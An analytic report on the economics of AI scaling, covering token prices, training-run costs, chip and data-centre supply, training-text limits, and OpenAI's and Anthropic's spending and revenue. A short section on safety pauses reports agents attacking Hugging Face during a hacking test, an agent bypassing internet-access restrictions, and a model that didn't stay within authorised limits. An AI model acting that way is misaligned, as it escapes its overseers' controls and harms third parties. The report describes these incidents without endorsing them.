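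Inference costs usually recur, but they can be a one-off expense, like training, when the result is reusable. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a $100,000 query could be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem. Once someone has found a proof, everyone can use it without running the model again.

### Why prices fall while bills rise

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends with the same data, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged for them, then fitted this equation:

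log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the cost of a fixed score changes. Among models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

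Both trends can hold at once because they concern different models. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a test for $100. A year later, a cheap model gets the same score for $15, while the new best model scores 70% for $500. The cost of a 50% score has fallen by 85%, and the cost of running the best model has risen fivefold.

Rising spending also accounts for some of the apparent progress in capability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering.

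*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the price of a token falls for a given level of capability. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores, and fits a regression in which price depends on capability and the month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price for a given capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Nearly all of that decline came from new models that were more capable than older ones but cost about the same, while the prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year.

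The table shows what each series holds constant. It includes an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that Zhu cites.

| Series | Held constant | Free to change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed score | Score on a benchmark | Model and number of tokens | Falls by a factor of 5–10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | Benchmark, always using frontier models | Score, model and number of tokens | Rises by a factor of 3–18 |
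| Emberson and Roodman | Level of performance, reached by the cheapest route | Model, reasoning effort and number of tokens | Falls by a factor of about 13 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | One token at a given capability | Model and tokens needed per task | Falls by about 40% |
| Zhu, same model | One token from the same model | Tokens needed per task | Falls by 7% |

A 40% fall is a factor of only 1.7, far below the other estimates for fixed performance. One reason is that Zhu averages over every listed model, including many that few people use. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, quality-adjusted prices fell by 86% a year when he counted each listing equally and by 95% when he weighted them by use. Buyers who switch quickly to good new models may therefore see prices fall much faster than his main figure. The estimates also cover different periods. All of the decline in Zhu's index came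 in 2025, and the index did not clearly move in the first seven months of 2026.

The size of the decline also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that models might have seen the questions during training. Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated decline from 40% to 29% a year, and the interval around the new estimate included zero.

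Customers care about the price of a finished task, and Zhu couldn't establish whether that price fell. He withdrew an earlier result on this because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. His data also can't confirm or refute Emberson and Roodman's estimate, because it includes only 14 of the 87 models behind it. The cost of a task could start rising again if chips become scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that demand for tokens will push up the price of frontier models, while everyday users move to smaller and cheaper ones.

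## Chips, power, data and time as limits on spending

For both training and inference, a developer mostly pays for hours of chip time. To turn a scaling law into a budget, it has to know how many FLOP a chip performs in an hour and what that hour costs.

### The cost of a training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

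cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform per second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 25% utilisation, it performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so a run of that size would take 562 million chip-hours. This would cost $1.1 billion at $2 per chip-hour, and 200,000 chips would need 117 days. The table shows how the cost changes with the assumptions, using ranges from Denain and Wu.

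| Assumptions for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% utilisation, $2 an hour | 562 million | $1.1 billion |
| 35% utilisation, $1.50 an hour | 401 million | $0.6 billion |
| 15% utilisation, $3 an hour | 936 million | $2.8 billion |
| As in the first row, but with 8-bit numbers | 367 million | $0.7 billion |
| As in the first row, but half the FLOP go to RL at 12.5% utilisation | 843 million | $1.7 billion |
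| As in the first row, but half the FLOP go to RL at 5.5% utilisation | 1,558 million | $3.1 billion |

The last two rows differ because Denain and Wu give two ranges for RL, 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. These ranges imply quite different prices for the same training run.

Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4, about $500 million, is lower than the figure in every row. At $2 an hour, the chips would have to sustain 56% of their 16-bit peak to keep the cost that low. Denain and Wu assumed low utilisation because they were studying companies that use the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. xAI may well have achieved higher utilisation. Even an outsider who knows exactly how many FLOP a run used could easily get its cost wrong by a factor of two.

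Electricity accounts for very little of the hourly price of renting an H100 chip. Epoch AI's chip data lists the H100 at $25,000 and 700 watts. Spread over four years of constant use, the purchase price comes to 71 cents an hour. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the chip itself adds less than 6 cents an hour. The rest of a $2 hourly rental price pays for servers, networking, buildings, cooling, idle time and the owner's profit.

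### How much of the growth comes from cheaper chips

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI finds that, over a longer period, the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance.

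If nothing else had changed, spending on the largest run would have had to grow about 3.4-fold (5/1.49) each year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips then account for a quarter of the growth in compute and extra spending for three-quarters. The true share of spending is probably somewhat lower, because Epoch AI multiplies each operation by the number of bits it handles. Its 49% therefore leaves out the savings from switching to shorter numbers, which roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform.

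Data on whole clusters give a similar split. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year. Their hardware cost has grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Higher spending therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance. The most expensive system in June 2022 cost $200 million, and the most expensive three years later cost over $7 billion.

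Training runs have grown faster than the clusters they run on, so developers must have trained for longer, used a larger share of each cluster, or got more out of each chip. None of these gains can continue for long. If a developer trains one model for two years, a rival that starts a year later with better methods and chips about 1.5 times as cost-effective may finish first.

### Most research money goes to experiments

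Besides final training runs, developers use research compute to test ideas on models of several sizes, generate training text and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated the share of research compute spending that goes to final runs at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

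| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released in a period starting one quarter later, to allow for the delay between paying for compute and releasing a model. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's total mainly covers compute it rented, so its actual research spending may be higher.

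These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs.

A scaling law for the final run covers only a small part of a developer's spending. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a final run and $9 billion on the research behind it, and uses a scaling law to predict what a $10 billion run would achieve. If the research budget can stay the same, total spending rises from $10 billion to $19 billion. If research has to grow in proportion to the run, the total rises to $100 billion. I don't know of any published law for predicting which of these to expect.

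Lourie and colleagues, citing Denain and Wu and earlier work by Ben Cottier and others, argue that experiments became expensive because researchers couldn't trust small ones. Their smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so testing the 256 combinations of settings they needed would cost about $500 at $2 per chip-hour. That is a large saving for questions about a model's design, but not for choosing its training text.

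Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic also spent more on compute for research and training in 2025 ($4.1 billion) than on inference for customers ($2.7 billion).

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are projected to spend $725 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. That would be 77% more than they spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Epoch AI puts AI capital spending across the industry at close to $1 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest cloud companies were on track in the third quarter of 2026 to invest more than their operations brought in. They would have to fund the difference from savings, borrowing or new investors.

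The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in its sales. The current growth rate is close to the 2.6-fold increase we would expect from a 77% larger budget and chips that are 49% more cost-effective.

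It would be hard for total compute to grow as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, the four companies would have to raise their spending from $725 billion to about $2.4 trillion in 2027 and $8 trillion in 2028 to buy five times as much new compute each year as the year before.

The compute used in individual training runs can grow faster than the world's total for a while because each run starts from a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by how many H100s it could replace. At 25% utilisation, that stock could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, over 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

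A developer's total use of compute is a tighter constraint. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute that year. If their combined share kept growing as fast as OpenAI's did in 2025, they would need all of it in four to six years, and they would have to outbid most other users long before then.

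The supply of chips can also rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's total. The number of chips rose by 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones.

### Waiting for parts, power and buildings

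A developer with the money to buy chips may still have to wait for them. An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the calculations; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. The main packaging process, TSMC's CoWoS, places the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

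Epoch AI finds that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. If AI companies need more logic dies, they can outbid the makers of phones and laptops. But they already buy nearly all the packaging and HBM, so to get more they have to wait for suppliers to build more production lines.

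The worst shortage in AI chip production has changed over time. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. In a separate analysis, it finds that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Memory's rising share doesn't prove a shortage, since newer chips also carry more memory.

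The finished chips need data centers to run in. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these figures for November, counting only the power available to the computing hardware.

| Data centre | Power in November 2026 | Planned power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
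| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 MW in 2028 |

San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment. It expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could be wrong. More power also doesn't always mean more compute. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity, even though New Carlisle has more power.

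According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months. Compute per watt at the record sites has therefore improved by about 40% a year. Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2 in July 2026 was 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At 25% utilisation, a site of that size could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly five times Grok 4's training compute.

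Construction times vary a lot. Colossus 2 went from no working capacity in early September 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October. Epoch AI's records for Google's Fort Wayne site begin in September 2024, but Epoch didn't expect the first chips there to be running until December 2026. A large site may also need new power lines and transformers, which utilities can take years to provide. Some developers install gas turbines instead of waiting. So a company can have chips it can't power, even though electricity is a tiny part of the hourly price.

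### When extra money raises prices

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI compared how many tokens the world's chips could produce with how many tokens people might want. It imagined running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, on every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

To answer a request, a chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters and the stored record of the conversation from memory for each token. Chips serve many users together so that one reading of the parameters covers all of them. Long prompts require more calculation and a larger record for each user, so the same chips produce far fewer tokens.

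| Length of prompt | Output tokens per second from all the chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Epoch AI adjusted this model to fit 111 real experiments, which lowered its estimate for a GB200 system by more than a third.

Demand is much harder to estimate. Some Apple engineers can reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every software developer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these employees, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The top of this range treats Apple's maximum allowance as normal use, which seems too high. Still, the estimate shows that developers giving agents long tasks could use up the supply, while short chatbot questions would leave plenty of it unused.

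Epoch AI also found that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing only 3.4-fold. At those rates, even a tenfold surplus would disappear in a little over two years. Capacity for running agents has since grown faster, rising 4.6-fold in a year according to a November report from Epoch AI. At that rate, the same surplus would last about three years. These calculations assume people keep using models of the same size, but in practice customers switch to smaller models as those models improve.

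If supply can't respond quickly, some of the extra spending goes into higher prices. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%. If total spending doubles, the price rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1+ε)) and the quantity by a factor of 2^(ε/(1+ε)).

| Elasticity of supply | Price after spending doubles | Compute after spending doubles |
|---|---|---|
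| 0 | 2.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 0.5 | 1.59 times | 1.26 times |
| 2 | 1.26 times | 1.59 times |
| 10 | 1.07 times | 1.88 times |

These supply elasticities are only examples, but the actual elasticity should be near zero over a few weeks and much higher over several years, once suppliers have built new factories. With an elasticity of 0.5, the industry would have to spend 1,000 times as much to get ten times the compute. One developer can get ten times the compute with a smaller increase in spending by outbidding the others, but this leaves less compute for them.

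Rental prices for chips rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% increase in the price of renting an H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022 and would normally be getting cheaper. It attributes the increase to demand for Claude and open-weight models, and to AI companies spending newly raised money on chips. At the higher price, a fixed budget rents 29% less compute. Anthropic has also rationed its compute by lowering customers' usage limits at busy times, so the posted price of a token can understate the shortage.

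### The supply of text

Buying more chips doesn't increase the supply of human-written text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the public stock of this text is worth about 300 trillion tokens for training, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for differences in quality and repeated use of the text. They expected developers to exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

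The scaling laws give a rough check on when developers could run out of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule becomes C = 0.3 × D², so ten times the compute needs about 3.2 times as much text. A compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 54 times Grok 4's total. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a run will reach that size in early 2028. Developers would run out sooner if they trained smaller models on more text, and later if they put more of their compute into RL, though RL would require more tasks and graders.

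Repeating text helps for a while. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of times the model sees them again after the first pass, and D_eff is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant R*, estimated at about 15.4, sets how quickly repetition loses its value.

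| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Value of the last pass compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 times | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 times | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 times | 8% |
| 100 | 16.4 times | 0.2% |

Four passes are almost as good as four times as much text, and after about 40 passes more repetition is practically worthless. D_eff, which replaces D in the Chinchilla formula, can never exceed 16.4 times the original text. Under the corrected coefficients, repetition can therefore cut the part of the loss due to limited text by at most about 64%, a limit that doesn't apply to fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that excess parameters lose value even faster than repeated text, so a developer short of text should put more of its extra compute into passes than into parameters. These results come from models far smaller than today's,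 and I would be wary of relying on the exact value of R* for a frontier run.

Developers can also have models write training text. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, so 300 trillion tokens would cost about $1.2 billion, which is not especially expensive. Getting text that teaches a model something new is harder than paying for it.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output. The text got worse with each generation, and rare content disappeared first. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the experiment was unrealistic because it threw away old data. In a simple statistical model, they show that the error grows steadily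 if each generation's output replaces the previous data, but stays below a fixed limit if the output is added to that data. I find adding data closer to reality, since developers aren't going to delete their human text, but avoiding collapse doesn't mean that the models improve.

Meta's smaller Llama 3 models improved at coding when they were trained on examples written by the 405-billion-parameter model, but that model didn't benefit from its own examples and sometimes got worse. Training on them did help once Meta ran the generated programs and used the results to filter and correct them. Synthetic text therefore seems to work well when a stronger model writes it or something outside the model checks it. The most capable models have no stronger model to learn from, so they depend on outside checks. This favours code and mathematics, where output is easier to check.

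### Pauses on safety grounds

In 2026, developers also paused or delayed some runs that they had the money and chips for. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused RL training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

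In September, an agent in training at OpenAI got around a restriction on internet access. The company responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

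OpenAI has since produced GPT-6.2 Astra, which did well in outside evaluations by Kan and Hong. Shelving the earlier release therefore didn't stop OpenAI from improving its models, though outsiders can't tell how much of the work on GPT-6.1 Astra it could reuse.

A pause may waste less compute than it seems to, because the developer can often use the chips for something else. Anthropic's compute costs about $110 million a day, so leaving a tenth of it idle for two weeks would waste around $150 million. Lost time could matter more, because the ECI record has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, a two-month delay would set a developer back about 2 points, which was GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1.

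A developer can pay for more safety researchers and more testing, but can't yet predict how much of either will make a model safe enough to release. OpenAI discovered the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra by testing the model after paying to train it, and an accurate forecast of the model's loss would not have revealed the problem earlier.

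## Whether revenue can pay for further scaling

A developer with a good scaling law can forecast the loss a model will reach in a $1 billion training run before paying for it, but can't forecast revenue the same way, because what customers will pay for a model depends on what else they can buy.

A one-point gain on a benchmark has no fixed price, because what a customer will pay for a model depends on what rivals offer. Suppose a model saves a firm $100 on a job, while a rival's model saves it $80 and costs $10. The rival's model leaves the firm $70 better off, so the firm will pay at most $30 for the better model. If the rival's model improves to save $95, that limit falls to $15, even though the better model hasn't changed. If both models instead save $50 more, the limit stays at $30 and the firm keeps the whole gain.

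OpenAI's models improved while its share of American companies' AI spending fell from 50% to 27% and Anthropic's rose to 40%, according to Quartz (2026). Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has since cut prices to win customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's own price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without these cuts and discounts, its revenue growth would have been about a tenth higher.

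A technical lead also fades quickly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at 6 to 12 months. If the extra revenue from a lead fades at the same rate, a lead that at first brings in an extra $100 million a month earns between $870 million and $1.7 billion in total. A training run the size of Grok 4's costs about $1.1 billion, excluding the experiments behind it.

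PitchBook expects the cost of switching suppliers to protect Anthropic for longer than its benchmark leads do. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) offers some support, reporting that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) notes that many customers can cut their spending at any time, and that five customers provide about a quarter of the company's revenue.

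### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend and earn

Anthropic's recent figures, including the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI reports for compute in the third quarter, are fairly reliable because the company published a prospectus on 26 October, before its public share sale, and added third-quarter results a week later. The third revision of the filing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 17 November. OpenAI has only filed confidentially, so its figures come from documents that journalists saw, from unnamed sources, or from the company's own statements.

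OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked audited accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) cites reports that OpenAI's cloud bill that year would exceed $15 billion, about three times its compute spending in 2024. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for 2024 and 2025.

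| Company and period | Compute ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute as a share of revenue | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 0.43 | – | – | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2024 | – | 0.39 | – | Prospectus, through the press |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 159% | Prospectus, through the press |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 8.95 | 16.3 | 55% | Prospectus, through the press |
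| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 9.9 | 16.95 | 58% | Amended prospectus, through the press |
| OpenAI, 2023 | – | about 1 (run rate) | – | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 5 | about 5.5 (run rate at year end) | – | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | over 15 | 13.1 | over 115% | Press reports; leaked accounts |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about 45 | about 35 | about 130% | Calculation from 3x growth; reported company forecast |

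A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it is well above booked revenue when a company is growing fast. OpenAI's run rate was about $21 billion at the end of 2025, but its booked revenue for that year was $13.1 billion. The compute figure for 2024 is probably too low, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute alone. Estimates built from press reports are sometimes close, though. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI's estimates add up to $6.8 billion, compared with $7.3 billion in the prospectus.

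The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud provider, OpenAI records only the share it receives, while Anthropic records the full price (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic's compute spending would be a larger share of its revenue if it used OpenAI's method.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute. By the second quarter of 2026, compute spending was down to 48% of revenue, and the company made its first operating profit. The share then rose to 58%, because compute spending grew by about 77% in one quarter while revenue grew by 47%. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed the increase on expensive short-term compute contracts. Higher compute spending and $2 billion of non-cash charges contributed to an operating loss of $567 million.

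Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and that serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or 15% of revenue. Partner fees and marketing took another 19% of revenue. Anthropic could therefore make a large profit by stopping research, but only until rivals overtook its models. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides shared compute between research and customers, so outsiders can't check the 15% figure.

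OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Jin reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) puts the loss at about $13.5 billion including share-based pay.

### When outside money has to fill the gap

A small model gives the date at which a developer can no longer pay for compute from revenue. Let S be its yearly spending on compute, R its yearly revenue, and m the share of revenue left after all other costs. If compute spending grows by a factor g each year and revenue by a factor r, then after t years

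gap = S × g^t − m × R × r^t

A negative gap means the developer has money left over. If g is larger than r, spending catches up with the available revenue after

t = ln(mR/S) / ln(g/r)

In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and bringing in revenue of about $68 billion a year. Its other costs, excluding the $2 billion of unusual charges, were about a third of revenue, which leaves $45 billion a year for compute. The table is based on the assumption that compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year.

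| Yearly growth in revenue | When the gap opens | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Never | $65 billion surplus | $485 billion surplus |
| 4 times | Never | $20 billion surplus | $80 billion surplus |
| 3 times | After 5 months | $25 billion gap | $235 billion gap |
| 2 times | After 2 months | $70 billion gap | $460 billion gap |

Surpluses and gaps are yearly rates. In this model, even a company whose revenue triples every year would need $235 billion a year in outside money within two years. If Anthropic's third-quarter growth continued for a year, its revenue would grow about 4.6-fold. That is just enough in the model, but compute spending in the same quarter grew much faster than fourfold a year.

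OpenAI already spends more than it earns. Dina, citing The Information and the Financial Times, reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion of cash on revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, and $40 billion on revenue of about $105 billion in 2027. Its total spending would therefore rise 1.8 times, from about $80 billion to $145 billion, while revenue triples. If revenue only doubled while spending went as planned, OpenAI would burn $75 billion in 2027.

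OpenAI's longer plan also relies on slower growth in spending. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives figures from a July presentation. For 2026 to 2030, OpenAI expected $840 billion of revenue, $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure, and $262 billion of other costs, leaving a shortfall of $278 billion.

If OpenAI spends about $45 billion on compute in 2026, a five-year total of $856 billion implies that its spending will grow about 1.7-fold a year. With chips improving by 49% a year, the compute it buys each year would grow about 2.5-fold, half the rate at which the largest training runs have grown since 2020. OpenAI is therefore asking investors to finance a plan in which scaling slows markedly. If it had planned to keep tripling its compute spending each year, the five-year bill would have been $5.4 trillion and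 the shortfall about $4.9 trillion.

OpenAI's plans change quickly. Its compute target for the period to 2030 rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). An error that large so early makes it hard to treat the forecast for 2030 as more than a statement of intent.

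Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. If a third of revenue went to other costs, Anthropic would need about $155 billion in annual revenue to pay for these deals, or 2.3 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It would reach that level in about 14 months if revenue doubled each year. Anthropic can also end some contracts early. From 2027, for example, it can leave its deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. But it can't cancel roughly $450 billion of its commitments, according to Asianet Newsable.

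### Revenue per unit of capability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has observed that AI revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. If that relation were stable, developers would have something close to a scaling law for revenue.

The evidence for it is thin. You and Bye report that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. That is yearly growth of 3.1, 4.7 and 7.5 times. The best models gained very roughly 15 ECI points a year over the same period, so the same gain came with a different revenue multiple each time. AI Futures may have counted different revenue. Two more years of growth at tenfold a year would bring $105 billion to $10.5 trillion, while growth at 3.1-fold a year would bring it to $1 trillion.

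With so few yearly observations, almost any two steadily growing quantities will appear to have a fixed relation. The two companies' revenues also grew at quite different rates. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), while OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled in the year to August. Yet their best models in September were only 2 ECI points apart.

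Revenue can also rise without any change in the models, as more people start using them. You and Bye expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if progress stopped. They suggest it jumps when models cross a threshold, as it did first with ChatGPT and then with coding agents around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Nobody knows how many such thresholds remain. Cunningham and colleagues add that models could get much better at narrow tasks, such as speeding up AI research, without improving as much at the broad range of work that people pay for.

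At least one forecast based on revenue trends has correctly predicted which AI company would have the higher revenue. Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* noted that Anthropic had grown tenfold a year since reaching $1 billion of annualised revenue, against 3.4-fold for OpenAI, and projected that it could take the lead by mid-2026. The forecast used no information about what the models could do. Epoch AI called extending these trends an aggressive way to forecast, and both companies reportedly expected to grow more slowly. By the end of July, Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in August.

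### What customers get for their money

Customers will keep raising their spending only if they gain from it or expect to. Anthropic's filing shows how much they pay but not whether they gain. The Indian Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. This twelvefold rise suggests that many firms have tried the models and found them worth paying for. But the number would also rise if firms were spending heavily on experiments and hadn't yet worked out which ones save money.

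PitchBook treats Anthropic's own use of Claude as strong evidence that the product is worth buying, because the company's engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. But the extra code still has to pass through review, testing and decisions about what to build, so it may not produce eight times as much useful software. Epoch AI found in May that Anthropic earned roughly $14 million of revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any other large technology company, and suggests that using AI could be part of the reason. But revenue per employee doesn't account for the cost of compute, which takes up more than half of Anthropic's revenue.

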